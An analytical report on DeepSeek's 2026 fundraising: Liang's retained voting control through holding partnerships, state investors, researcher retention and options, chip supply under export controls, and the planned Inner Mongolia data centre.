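Liang's share of the votes is much larger than his total stake, which measures his claim on profits. After the second round, DeepSeek's direct shareholders were Liang with 25.6%, Cheng'en with 49.7%, Chengyan with 17.3%, Chengli with 7.0% and the national AI fund with about 0.4%. If Liang decides how Cheng'en votes, he controls about 99.6% of the votes. GMT Eight credited him with near-total voting control in April, when Cheng'en held almost all the shares, so he probably does decide how Cheng'en votes.

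### Why use partnerships at all

Liang would have kept a majority even without the holding partnerships. If all the investors had bought ordinary shares, they would now have 24.7% of the votes, against 75.3% for Liang and his High-Flyer colleagues. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's articles or approve a merger, and 75.3% would be enough for that too.

The partnerships seem more useful for protecting Liang against contractual limits on his control. Large investors in private companies often negotiate a board seat or a veto over decisions such as a sale of the business or a big change of plan. A founder who agrees to such a veto is bound by it even if he has three-quarters of the votes. Liang made it much harder for investors to ask for a veto by making them limited partners on fixed terms. The arrangement also protects his control in later rounds, because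 selling new shares through a partnership he runs reduces his claim on profits but leaves him nearly all the votes.

Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, cites a source who gives another explanation, that leading the first round with 20 billion yuan of his own money would let Liang keep steering the company. His investment helped somewhat. If outsiders had supplied all 51 billion yuan at the same valuation, they would have owned about 14.5% of DeepSeek after the first round instead of 8.8%, and Liang would still have controlled the company comfortably.

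### The state as an investor

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, the state fund from the first round, got better terms than any other investor. It invested directly in DeepSeek, and The Standard reports that it has a vote and is exempt from the lock-up. The roughly 1 billion yuan it reportedly paid in each round would give it about 0.39% of the company.

The fund's vote is too small to decide anything, but as a registered shareholder it can attend meetings and ask to see the accounts without relying on a contract with Liang. Tech Buzz China argues that this gives Beijing visibility without control, which seems fair. The fund's freedom to sell may be less useful than it sounds, because even if DeepSeek applies to list by mid-2027, the three-year rule for recent buyers would hold the fund's first shares until about mid-2029. It could then sell roughly two years before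 the other first-round investors.

When the deal closed, Liang was the largest investor and the state contributed about 2% of the total. Press reports in May had described a much larger state role. Lazarus wrote that DeepSeek had just taken its first outside investment from the Chinese government, led by the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), which finances the country's chipmakers. The deal had not closed at that point, and the *Financial Times* had reported only talks, according to TMTPost.

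The May reports were partly right about where the state's money came from, because the third phase of the Big Fund backs the national AI fund, according to Tech Buzz China. But the 1 billion yuan investment was a small part of the 51 billion yuan round and did not lead it. It is not known why the larger role fell through. A lead investor normally helps set the terms and often expects a board seat, which would have been hard to reconcile with what Liang wanted.

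State money grew sharply in the second round. State investors supplied about 27% of the round, according to DoNews's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光：腾讯宁德时代领投，国资占比27%* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting. The sums implied by the register are consistent with that figure. Two vehicles linked to CICC, a state-backed investment bank, together paid about 2 billion yuan. Adding China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom, the national AI fund, and the funds linked to China Life and SMIC brings the total to 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round's 105.5 billion. Without the SMIC-linked fund, the share would be just under 26%, so the exact percentage depends on which companies count as state investors.

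These investors' second-round purchases and the national AI fund's earlier one total about 5% of DeepSeek. Only the AI fund's 0.39% carries a vote that Liang does not control. China Mobile, one of the largest state-owned companies in the world, accepted the same kind of partnership as the private investors. Yang reports that one state-owned investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. Liang evidently did not make a second exception for it.

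The size of the round may partly explain the increase, since few private investors in China can spend several billion yuan on one company. Yang also found that many investors took part partly to support Chinese AI models. Such investors may care less about having a vote than a fund that has to earn a return would.

### Whether Liang gave up any control

On paper, Liang gave up almost no control. Outside investors cannot outvote him, even together, and most of them cannot vote at all. Fan and Li reported that he suspended the second round in July partly because he was annoyed about a leak. Investors were still willing to buy when he reopened it. He would have been less likely to suspend the round if he had badly needed their money.

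The partnership agreements may contain some limits. Chinese partnership law requires these agreements to state when and how the partners can replace the general partner, and it lets limited partners sue over violations of their interests. Removing Chengce would be the investors' most direct way to gain power over DeepSeek's shares. The agreements are private, but the conditions for removal are probably narrow, given how little Liang conceded elsewhere.

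The state can put pressure on DeepSeek without owning any of it. According to Lazarus, China's top economic planning body gave the order about American money to Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance. It used its authority as a government body, not as a shareholder. DeepSeek is subject to the same authorities and will need regulatory approval to list in Shanghai. Its state investors therefore add little to the power Beijing already has, though they may make it easier for officials to follow what the company is doing.

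Liang accepted closer ties to the state. In early 2025 he was reportedly wary of investors with government links because they might put off users abroad. By November 2026 a state fund was a shareholder and state-owned telecom companies were in one of his partnerships. Foreign governments and businesses that already distrusted DeepSeek now have another reason to do so, and the investors' lack of voting rights is unlikely to reassure many of them.

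Investors that are also business partners have a different kind of influence, because a company that DeepSeek relied on for much of its revenue or equipment could threaten to take its business elsewhere. Tencent added DeepSeek's model to its Yuanbao app in February 2025, and CATL sells energy storage that data centres need, as TMTPost notes. Yicai points out that phone and appliance makers control devices through which people might use DeepSeek's models, while telecom operators have cloud services and business customers. Some of the internet companies in the second round will work with DeepSeek commercially, according to one of Yang's sources.

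But any large customer or supplier would have this influence, whether or not it had invested. Owning shares might even make such a company more cautious, since it would lose money by harming DeepSeek. The influence is also spread among many companies with different interests, and Tencent, the biggest of them, has its own models that compete with DeepSeek's. No public evidence yet shows that an investor has used a commercial relationship to change one of Liang's decisions.

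Song Sihang's *压力给到梁文锋一边了* (2026) argues that Liang has nevertheless changed course since he began raising money. Song observes that DeepSeek now puts more weight on value for money and commercial products, and points to its decision in November to charge developers separately for tools such as web search and speech. The timing fits, but it does not show that investors caused the change. Song also describes complaints about DeepSeek's limited capacity, and a company short of computing power would have good reason to charge more for heavy use whoever owned it.

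Liang now has his own reasons to care about DeepSeek's valuation. At the second-round price, his stake is worth about 408 billion yuan (about $61 billion). The value of his employees' options also depends on the share price. If DeepSeek becomes more commercial, it could be because Liang and his staff want the shares to rise, even if no investor asked for the change.

A listing would probably change more than the two funding rounds did. DeepSeek would have to publish regular accounts showing how much it earns and how much it spends on research. Its shares would trade daily, so a disappointing model could reduce the value of employees' options within hours. Public shareholders would also normally have votes. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, the votes under Liang's control would fall from 99.6% to about 90%, and his claim on profits from 67% to about 61%.

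The holding partnerships will also eventually have to let investors exit. They could sell their DeepSeek shares on the market and pass on the money, or hand the shares to the investors. Either way, Liang would lose control of the votes attached to those shares. If the partnerships disposed of all their shares after a listing of that size, Liang and his High-Flyer colleagues would still have about 68% of the votes, just above the two-thirds needed for major decisions. Another large share sale or a generous issue of employee options could take them below that threshold.

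## Keeping researchers as a reason to raise money

A common explanation for DeepSeek's decision to seek outside money is that it was losing researchers. The argument has four premises:

1. Rival companies were offering DeepSeek's researchers far more than DeepSeek paid them.
2. DeepSeek also gave its staff options, but these had no price set by outsiders.
3. A sale of shares to outside investors would set a price.
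4. Employees who believed that price would be less likely to leave.

Three days after news of the talks broke, *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) quoted an unnamed industry insider who made most of this case and added that the move came "too late". *Chinese AI star DeepSeek eyes $10 billion valuation* (Zhang, 2026) attributes much the same view to investors. DeepSeek did not comment.

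Liang at least shared the worry. According to Liu Jing (2026), *DeepSeek Financing Story*, he told investors at the online meeting in May that keeping the team stable was DeepSeek's greatest risk and mattered more than money or resources. Liu Jing warns that the wording is approximate, but the article appeared on 18 June, about a month before the transcript leaked, so this remark is better supported than most of the transcript.

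### What an outside price does for an option

An employee stock option lets its holder buy shares at a set price, called the exercise price. Employees usually earn their options gradually, often over four years, and lose any they haven't yet earned if they leave.

In an invented example, a company has 100 million shares, and an engineer there holds options to buy 10,000 of them at 20 yuan each. The managers value the company at 5 billion yuan, or 50 yuan a share. On paper, the engineer's gain is 30 yuan a share, or 300,000 yuan. But the managers set the valuation themselves and had an obvious reason to set it high. If the engineer suspects that a share is worth only 25 yuan, the gain shrinks to 50,000 yuan, and a rival's offer of an extra 200,000 yuan in cash looks better.

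Then an outside investor buys new shares at 50 yuan. The paper gain is still 300,000 yuan, but someone has now risked money at that price, so the engineer has much less reason to doubt it. If the investor pays 80 yuan, the gain doubles to 600,000 yuan.

But the engineer still has no cash, and would have to pay 200,000 yuan to turn the options into shares that nobody is obliged to buy. Selling them would require a stock-market listing, a takeover or a buyback, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares from staff.

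Liu Xiaojie's source expected DeepSeek's fundraising to set a price for employees' options and help employees cash them out. Based on the company register, it appears to have only set a price. Outsiders bought only new shares in the two rounds, so their money went to DeepSeek rather than to existing shareholders. DeepSeek could have used some of it to buy out its employees, but there are no reports that it did. Chinese company law also stops holders of pre-listing shares from selling for a year after a listing. If DeepSeek lists in 2027 as planned, its staff will probably have to wait until 2028 to sell.

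The options could be worth a great deal by then. DeepSeek has only a few hundred employees. If it divided the reported pool of 17.5 billion yuan equally among 400 employees, each would have options on shares worth about 44 million yuan (more than $6 million), or 11 million for each of four years. The actual split must be uneven, and DeepSeek presumably reserved part of the pool for future recruits.

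These sums depend heavily on the exercise price, which nobody has reported. An option to buy at the full first-round price would have yielded no gain if exercised on the day the round closed. By November, after the second round, the gain would have been 42% of the exercise price. An option with an exercise price near zero would have been worth almost as much as the share itself from the start.

*DeepSeek无人创业* (2026), an article from the Chinese venture-capital news service PEdaily, reports that important and long-serving employees received substantial options, but that DeepSeek's ownership records did not yet show a clear vehicle for staff shares. The options may still be contractual promises, or Liang may have set aside shares inside one of the older partnerships.

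### The departures and the rival offers

Four departures appear in almost every account. The dates and new jobs below come from PEdaily.

| Researcher | Work at DeepSeek | New job | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli | V2 model | Head of Xiaomi's MiMo AI lab | November 2025 |
| Wang Bingxuan | DeepSeek's first language model | Tencent's Hunyuan model team | Late 2025 |
| Ruan Chong | Models that handle images as well as text | Chief scientist at DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company | January 2026 |
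| Guo Daya | R1 reasoning model | A head of agent development at ByteDance's Seed lab | April 2026 |

Most of these moves came in the six months before the first talks with investors became public, which fits the argument. Ruan's may not belong with the others, because he left DeepSeek in early 2025, about a year before he joined DeepRoute.ai, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), a summary of a Chinese article. *DeepSeek Before V4* also names a fifth researcher who left, Wei Haoran, a core author of DeepSeek's models for reading text in images, and dates his departure to around the Chinese New Year of 2026.

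The evidence on pay is weaker. Liu Xiaojie cites industry estimates that DeepSeek's salaries were not low but that rivals offered at least double. A week later, *DeepSeek Reportedly Initiates $20 Billion Valuation Funding Round* (Zhang, 2026) put the offers at two to three times DeepSeek's salaries, possibly based on the same rumours. According to Tech Buzz China, Guo's package at ByteDance was reportedly close to 100 million yuan a year. That would be five times the top annual pay for elite specialists, which *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) puts at 20 million yuan. Guo may have been a rare exception, or someone may have counted several years of ByteDance stock as one year's pay. Rivals were still very likely outbidding DeepSeek, since in both sets of figures a few people earn enormous sums.

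Pay was probably not the only thing that drew Luo, Ruan and Guo away, since all three moved into leadership jobs. DeepSeek's research staff has roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else, according to PEdaily, so it had few such jobs to offer, and a share price would not have created more.

### How many people left

Tech Buzz China reports that 25 of the 391 people (6.4%) listed as authors on DeepSeek's 27 technical papers had left by June 2026. Only two had left among the 15 who appeared most often on the papers for three of DeepSeek's main models. The newsletter does not say who made this count or how. PEdaily says it had earlier checked the contributor lists on DeepSeek's papers and found that few core researchers had left. It may be the source of the numbers, but its November article does not repeat them.

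DeepSeek makes such a count possible by marking former employees in its author lists. Its report on the V4 model marked 10 of nearly 300 contributors as departed, as TechNode (2026) noted in April. Someone could have reached 25 by adding up these marks across the papers and checking them against news of people's new jobs. The total of 391 is plausible because the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, separately counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven foundational papers, and the other 20 papers would add some names.

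The 6.4% departure figure probably makes DeepSeek look a little more stable than it was. It is cumulative, not annual, and counts in its base many people who had hardly had time to leave. The Hoover Institution found 223 authors on the first five foundational papers, and the next two added 133. If all 25 departures came from the earlier group, about 11% of that group had left. An author list also can't show who resigned after the paper came out.

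Even 11% is low for a company whose researchers were getting offers of double their pay, and it shows that DeepSeek's research team was not breaking up before the round. ByteDance's Seed lab lost nearly 70 technical specialists in one year, according to ChinaTechNews, but Seed is a much larger team and the article doesn't give its total size, so its rate of departures can't be calculated.

Even a few departures can hurt a research lab. TechNode reported that at least five core members had left since mid-2025, and between them they had worked on base models, reasoning, reading text in images and multimodal research. Liang could reasonably fear losing the next researcher with an idea like multi-head latent attention, even if nine out of ten colleagues stayed.

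### Whether a price kept anyone

PEdaily found that news of departures had become rare after the first round, and said the options had helped. This is the most direct evidence for the argument's last premise, but it isn't strong, because only five months had passed since the round closed, few people had been leaving beforehand, and journalists hear about famous researchers who resign but not about most of the others.

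Even before outsiders bought shares in DeepSeek, staff also had reasons to stay that were unrelated to the share price. PEdaily describes a workplace without overtime, clocking in or formal performance targets, where a young researcher with a good idea can get resources for it. Fortune (2026) quotes Liang explaining that research needs a relaxed environment. The magazine says he was talking to staff, but the discussion lasted nearly four hours, so it was more likely the May meeting with investors. Tech Buzz China adds that open releases earn researchers a public reputation that would be hard to gain at a closed lab.

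A high share price could even make some employees leave sooner. Once they can sell their shares, those holding tens of millions of yuan's worth will no longer need a salary, and investors are eager to back new AI companies. PEdaily lists senior people from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance who founded start-ups in 2026, but says that DeepSeek employees almost never do. The options give employees a reason to stay until the listing, but much less reason to stay afterwards unless DeepSeek keeps granting new ones.

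### The promise not to poach

According to Liu Jing, Liang's most important requirement for investors, whether large companies or venture funds, was that they not recruit DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start their own businesses. He was willing to help other companies, even ones that build competing models, on the same condition. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) traces the report to an outlet affiliated with the Chinese business site 36Kr, which said that Liang set the requirement at the May meeting. No contract is public, so the promise may be a binding clause or an informal understanding that investors would be embarrassed to break.

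The promise covers only some of the companies that might hire DeepSeek's researchers. Of the four employers in the table, only Tencent is a known investor in DeepSeek. ByteDance, which reportedly made the most expensive offer, has made no known promise of this kind. An investor's promise also doesn't stop a DeepSeek researcher from applying for a job.

Tencent's promise makes it more convincing that Liang raised money partly to keep researchers, because he used some of his bargaining power to protect his team rather than to raise the price. It also makes the effect of the options harder to measure, because both protections began at the same time. If fewer people left after June, Tencent's restraint may have mattered as much as the new share price.

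### Why retention explains $300 million but not 51 billion yuan

The original plan to sell about 3% of DeepSeek for $300 million seems mainly intended to set a share price, since a small sale to a credible buyer is enough to value every share. Crossing River's *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round* describes pricing employee options as the plan's main purpose.

The extra money raised in June made the price somewhat more believable, since several big investors had now accepted it, but the first few billion yuan would have made it almost as believable. Liang's own 20 billion helped even less, because a founder's investment in his own company doesn't show what outsiders think it is worth.

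DeepSeek could have used the cash to raise salaries, as analysts suggested to Liu Xiaojie, but that would have taken far less than 51 billion yuan. If DeepSeek had 400 employees and paid each of them another 5 million yuan a year, the raises would cost 2 billion yuan a year. Tech Buzz China reports that a person close to the company estimated its total spending at $300 million to $500 million a year, so the round could have covered all of that spending for at least 15 years. The estimate may be too low, since according to the leaked transcript DeepSeek would need about $1 billion in revenue to cover all its costs. Even then, the money would last more than seven years.

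On 25 June, nine days after the round closed, DeepSeek announced on WeChat that it was trying to "at least double the size of all departments", according to Tam's Bloomberg report, *DeepSeek plans to double staff across all departments* (2026). Liu Xiaojie's *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (2026) reports that it advertised 33 kinds of job in seven categories. More than ten thousand people soon applied, according to 钛媒体's *面试完DeepSeek后，我有种幻灭感* (2026), but the number of applicants is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek could keep its best researchers.

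Much of the later hiring was for products rather than research. By 19 May, DeepSeek had recruited Cui Tianyi, a former engineer at the trading firm Jane Street, according to *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* (Chow, 2026). A harness is the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks by itself, as an agent. *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (Tao, 2026) reports that Cui advertised about 150 more jobs in September, all in engineering and none in AI research. A month later, DeepSeek merged the harness team with its web, app and platform teams and began looking urgently for product managers, PEdaily reports.

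This expansion is also cheap compared with the round. Another 400 employees at 2 million yuan each would cost 800 million yuan a year, less than 2% of 51 billion. But some of them would need expensive equipment. The June advertisements included jobs building data centres in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). Filling a data centre with chips costs far more than paying the people who build it.

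## Buying chips as a reason to raise money

DeepSeek could spend 51 billion yuan on chips within a few years, but it could hardly spend that much on salaries. The argument for raising money is that stronger models need more compute than Liang and High-Flyer can now pay for. *China’s DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation*, by Liu, Yang and Osawa, gave this as the purpose when it broke the news of the talks in April 2026. It cited five people who said DeepSeek wanted more money for the costly contest to build leading models.

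The main objection to this explanation comes from Liang, who said in 2024 that DeepSeek was short of chips, not money. According to the leaked, unconfirmed transcript, he told investors much the same in May 2026.

### Why a bigger model needs more chips

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token of training text for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token. Tech Buzz China notes that V3 activates only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. This is one reason its final training run was cheap.

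A model with ten times V3's active parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need 100 times the computation. V3's final run took 2.788 million GPU hours, so this one would take about 279 million. At the same rent of $2 an hour, it would cost about $558 million. The run would take about 19 months on 20,000 chips of the same speed, but only three months on 125,000.

According to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's compute was equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He reportedly said that training a model as large as the biggest in existence would take about 50,000 of the newer GB300s. By Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so 50,000 of them equal about 125,000 H100s. Digital Citizen is a weak source and the talk is unconfirmed, but the figures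 are at least realistic for a training run of that size.

Liang also says in the transcript that DeepSeek sizes its models by what it can afford. Digital Citizen puts the current limit at around 10 billion active parameters, which can't be right, since V3 already used 37 billion in 2024. The Chinese word for ten billion can also loosely mean tens of billions, so a translator may have taken it too literally.

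According to the transcript, the United States has about twenty times as much compute as China, and China is between six months and two years behind. The real compute gap may be larger. Tech Buzz China cites a report that Anthropic committed to spend about $15 billion a year on compute from SpaceX. At $2 an hour per H100, that would rent about 850,000 of them around the clock, more than 40 times what DeepSeek had.

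Weijin Research, also cited by Tech Buzz China, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 trailed the leading Western models by about seven months on average. If so, DeepSeek gets a lot out of each chip, and Tech Buzz China argues that capital alone can't explain how good a model is. But following methods others have proven is cheaper than discovering them. In The Low Down's version of the transcript, Liang also told investors that he saw no ceiling to scaling language models. If he is right, DeepSeek will need many more chips just to stay seven months behind.

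Liang says in the same version that DeepSeek's exploratory research into how models could keep learning after training needs ideas and hardly any chips. His answers about labelled training data conflict. He first says that DeepSeek can't afford as much high-quality labelling as the American labs, and later that its existing capital is enough and the limit is time.

### Whether Mythos changed Liang's mind

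On 26 June 2026, The Information reported that the release of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded Liang to change his mind and raise money from outside investors, citing three people familiar with his thinking. Anthropic had released the preview in April and described the model as powerful enough to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

The Mythos preview could have prompted the round, but the timing is tight. The first report of DeepSeek's talks appeared on 17 April, so Liang had at most 16 days to react to the preview, decide to sell shares and approach investors. He could decide that fast because he owns nearly all of the company. DataFunTalk's *DeepSeek Raises Record ¥50 B in First Round* dates the start of the round to early April, which would leave almost no time for Mythos to have caused it. But DataFunTalk also describes the valuation rising fivefold in 21 days,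 exactly the gap between The Information's reports of 17 April and 8 May, so its "early April" probably refers loosely to 17 April.

A report from February 2025 is better evidence that DeepSeek was already thinking about outside money for chips. R1 had brought in more users than DeepSeek could serve, and The Information reported that the company was considering outside funding for the first time. The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* (2025) summarises the reason as a need for more chips and servers to serve users and develop models. A source at DeepSeek dismissed the report as a "rumor", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says*. The sources on both sides are anonymous, so it is unclear how serious any discussions were.

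DeepSeek had also begun advertising data-centre jobs in Ulanqab by April 2026 (香港中通社, *DeepSeek擬在內蒙古建大型AI數據中心*, 2026). A company doesn't usually choose a site and start hiring for it within a couple of weeks, so Liang had probably planned to expand before he saw what Mythos could do.

Mythos may have affected the size of the round more than the decision to hold one. DeepSeek's first target was $300 million. By 8 May, The Information was reporting a target of up to 50 billion yuan, with Liang planning to make the largest investment himself. If Liang had already concluded from Mythos by 17 April that DeepSeek needed far more compute, he would probably have asked for more than $300 million. He could have reached that conclusion over the next three weeks, but by then investors were also offering much more money at a much higher valuation, which might have been reason enough to raise the target.

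### What DeepSeek was spending before the rounds

Published estimates of DeepSeek's costs range from a few million dollars to about a billion, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Renting chips for V3's final run | DeepSeek's own report |
| Tens of millions of dollars | One training run for a leading model | One unnamed person close to DeepSeek, cited by Tech Buzz China |
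| Over $500 million | One training run | No identifiable source |
| $300 million to $500 million | A year's total spending | The same person, cited by Tech Buzz China |
| About $300 million | A year's costs at the rate of January to July 2026 | Calculated from figures two unnamed people gave The Information |
| About $1 billion | Revenue needed each year to cover all costs | Leaked transcript |

The $300 million figure is the best sourced of the annual figures. Two people who knew DeepSeek's financial data told The Information that its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about 475 million yuan and its net loss about 715 million. Ignoring tax and interest, its costs were therefore about 1.19 billion yuan, or about 2 billion a year. This agrees with the lower end of Tech Buzz China's range.

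Neither figure necessarily shows how much DeepSeek paid for chips. A company that buys a cluster normally spreads the price in its accounts over the years it expects to use the cluster. A purchase of 20 billion yuan spread over five years would add 4 billion yuan to each year's costs, twice DeepSeek's total costs at the 2026 rate. So DeepSeek had probably not been buying chips on that scale before the first round, at least not on its own books.

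Tens of millions of dollars for a run is plausible for a model several times more demanding than V3, but the figure relies on one person's word and probably leaves out failed experiments and staff. At the other estimate, over $500 million, a single run would use up at least a year of DeepSeek's spending. That figure could be the price of a cluster mistaken for the cost of a run, since 20,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $500 million. It might also be the cost of training a much larger model, since a run 100 times the size of V3's would cost $558 million. In either case, it would not be a good estimate of what DeepSeek has paid so far.

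The transcript's $1 billion is more than three times the annual rate implied by The Information's figures. It is harder to compare, though, because Liang may have been describing a year in which DeepSeek had already expanded.

### How long the money would last

According to the transcript, Liang told investors that buying 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of chips in a year would be an excellent result. That is 20 times what High-Flyer paid for its second cluster, by Yu's figures.

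At that rate, the first round's 51 billion yuan would last about two and a half years. The two rounds together raised 156.5 billion, enough for almost eight years. If DeepSeek also spent 2 billion a year on everything else and earned nothing, the first round would last 2.3 years and both rounds about seven.

The calculation supports the claim that Liang's old sources of money could no longer cover the cost. High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025 were only about a quarter of what he hoped to spend on chips. His own investment of 20 billion yuan in the first round would pay for one year of buying at that level, and he would need the same amount for the next year.

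The original $300 million target fits the argument less well. It would have covered about a year of DeepSeek's costs at the old rate, but only five weeks of chip purchases at 20 billion yuan a year. DeepSeek had also begun to expand without investors' money. Digital Citizen reports that the company had added much of its compute in the two months before Liang's talk, which was about four weeks before the first round closed.

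### Whether DeepSeek can buy enough chips

Liang's figure of 20 billion yuan seems to be an estimate of what DeepSeek could buy, and he would presumably have spent more if he could. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since 2022. It and its allies also restrict the machines used to make such chips. SMIC, the Chinese company that reportedly makes Huawei's AI chips, depends on an older manufacturing process, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes to these equipment controls. The controls therefore limit the supply of alternatives to Nvidia as well.

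Nvidia had started shipping its H200 chip to China after the US approved limited exports, according to a July 2026 report linked in *DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026). It is unclear whether DeepSeek received any of these chips.

DeepSeek has reportedly also obtained chips that the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells, a generation that includes the GB300. In the transcript, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The two reports make the purchases likely but do not prove them.

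Huawei reportedly allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to the bigger internet companies. ChinaTalk reports that Liang bought them mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. The chips are slow by Nvidia's standards. Huawei rates the Ascend 950 at 1 petaflop, or a million billion operations a second, when it calculates with eight-bit numbers. Nvidia rates its H100 at about 2 petaflops and its GB300 at about 5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, also puts the Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100.

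Liang estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. He was apparently comparing them with the GB300, since he said a very large model requires 50,000 GB300s or about 200,000 Ascend 950s. His ratio is slightly more favorable to Huawei than the five to one in the specifications. Using so many more chips also requires more networking and probably more power, and some speed is lost as the chips exchange data. By Liang's ratio, the 16,000 chips from Huawei are equivalent to 4,000 GB300s, or 8% of what he said such a model requires.

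Several companies richer than DeepSeek want the same Huawei chips. In April, DeepSeek released V4, which could run on Huawei's hardware. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then all contacted Huawei about new orders, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). So DeepSeek's model increased the competition for chips that DeepSeek might want to buy. Huawei was aiming to ship around 750,000 Ascend 950 series chips in 2026, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*, and demand might exceed that. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and identifies the main bottleneck as high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI processor.

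Huawei's chips have also been harder to train on. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written before V4's release, reports that using them delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still served most of its users on Western hardware. Since then, Zhipu has trained its GLM-5 models on Huawei's chips, according to Tech Buzz China. ChinaTalk describes Liang as cautiously optimistic about doing the same, though investors asked him about this more than anything else.

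Liang's objection is therefore only partly right. DeepSeek can't order 50,000 GB300s as an American lab could, however much cash it has. But money helps a company buy scarce chips from middlemen, pay Huawei's prices or rent someone else's machines. Liang reportedly told investors that paying 50%, 100% or even 200% more for a Huawei system could be acceptable, which implies that money does affect how much compute DeepSeek can get.

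### Why DeepSeek doubled the second round

If DeepSeek could spend only 20 billion yuan a year on chips, it didn't need another 105.5 billion within five months of closing the first round. According to DoNews's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target midway because Nvidia's high-end chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted protection against an AI bubble.

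The first reason implies that DeepSeek expected to keep buying Nvidia chips. If their price doubled, the chips Liang hoped to buy for 20 billion yuan would cost 40 billion, and the money from the two rounds would last less than four years instead of almost eight. It isn't known how much prices rose, or whether DeepSeek was paying Nvidia's official prices or a middleman's.

The second reason applies even if DeepSeek can't find enough chips. Investors who are eager to buy AI shares in October may refuse the following spring if the market crashes, and the same crash could reduce High-Flyer's fee income. A company with cash could continue its research and would probably find chips cheaper, because failing competitors would stop ordering them. This is a sensible reason to raise money, but it doesn't mean DeepSeek had a use for all the money in 2026. DeepSeek has not said how much it intends to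 keep in reserve.

Fan and Li had earlier said the second round was meant to fund an ambitious expansion, including more computing capacity. By then, DeepSeek was planning something much larger than anything High-Flyer had built.

### The data centre in Inner Mongolia

At the end of July, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to add 1 gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres northwest of Beijing. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, DeepSeek would build its own facility and lease more capacity from other companies. Two people familiar with the plan said DeepSeek wanted at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. These sources are anonymous, but one of DeepSeek's job advertisements also mentions a gigawatt-scale data-centre campus.

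AI companies measure data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A facility of this size would be far larger than any a Chinese company had in operation, though some American projects are planned at 3 or 5 gigawatts. Ulanqab's average temperature of about 4°C would reduce the energy needed for cooling.

In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, ten times its earlier allocation and about a fifth of Huawei's reported 2026 target for the whole series. If each chip is equivalent to half an H100, as Epoch AI estimates, they would add four times the compute that DeepSeek had in May. Huawei would have to give DeepSeek much higher priority than before, and DeepSeek is in a better position to ask for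 that with 100 billion yuan.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to use this cluster for inference, not training. The largest known chip plan would therefore mainly serve users, and would help with training only by freeing Nvidia chips that DeepSeek now uses for inference. The cluster also wouldn't use all of the site's power. A gigawatt divided among 160,000 chips is more than 6 kilowatts each, several times what a chip is likely to need, even including cooling.

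Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a 1-gigawatt data centre with the most advanced chips could cost $50 billion, or about 335 billion yuan. DeepSeek's two rounds in 2026 would together pay for less than half of that. At 20 billion yuan a year, DeepSeek would need almost 17 years to pay the full price. 香港中通社 notes that Chinese data centres usually cost less to build and that the price depends heavily on the chips. DeepSeek could also lease part of the capacity and pay for it year by year.

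## Inference costs, low prices and revenue

Another explanation for the fundraising is that DeepSeek needed help paying to serve its users, since its chatbot is free and its API is among the cheapest in the world. Financial figures reported in 2026 suggest that DeepSeek makes money on paying customers despite its low prices, and loses money elsewhere.

### Cost, price and subsidy

A low price is a subsidy only if it is below cost and someone else covers the difference. If DeepSeek spends 1 yuan to process a million tokens and charges 2 yuan, it is not subsidising the customer, even if a rival charges 50 yuan.

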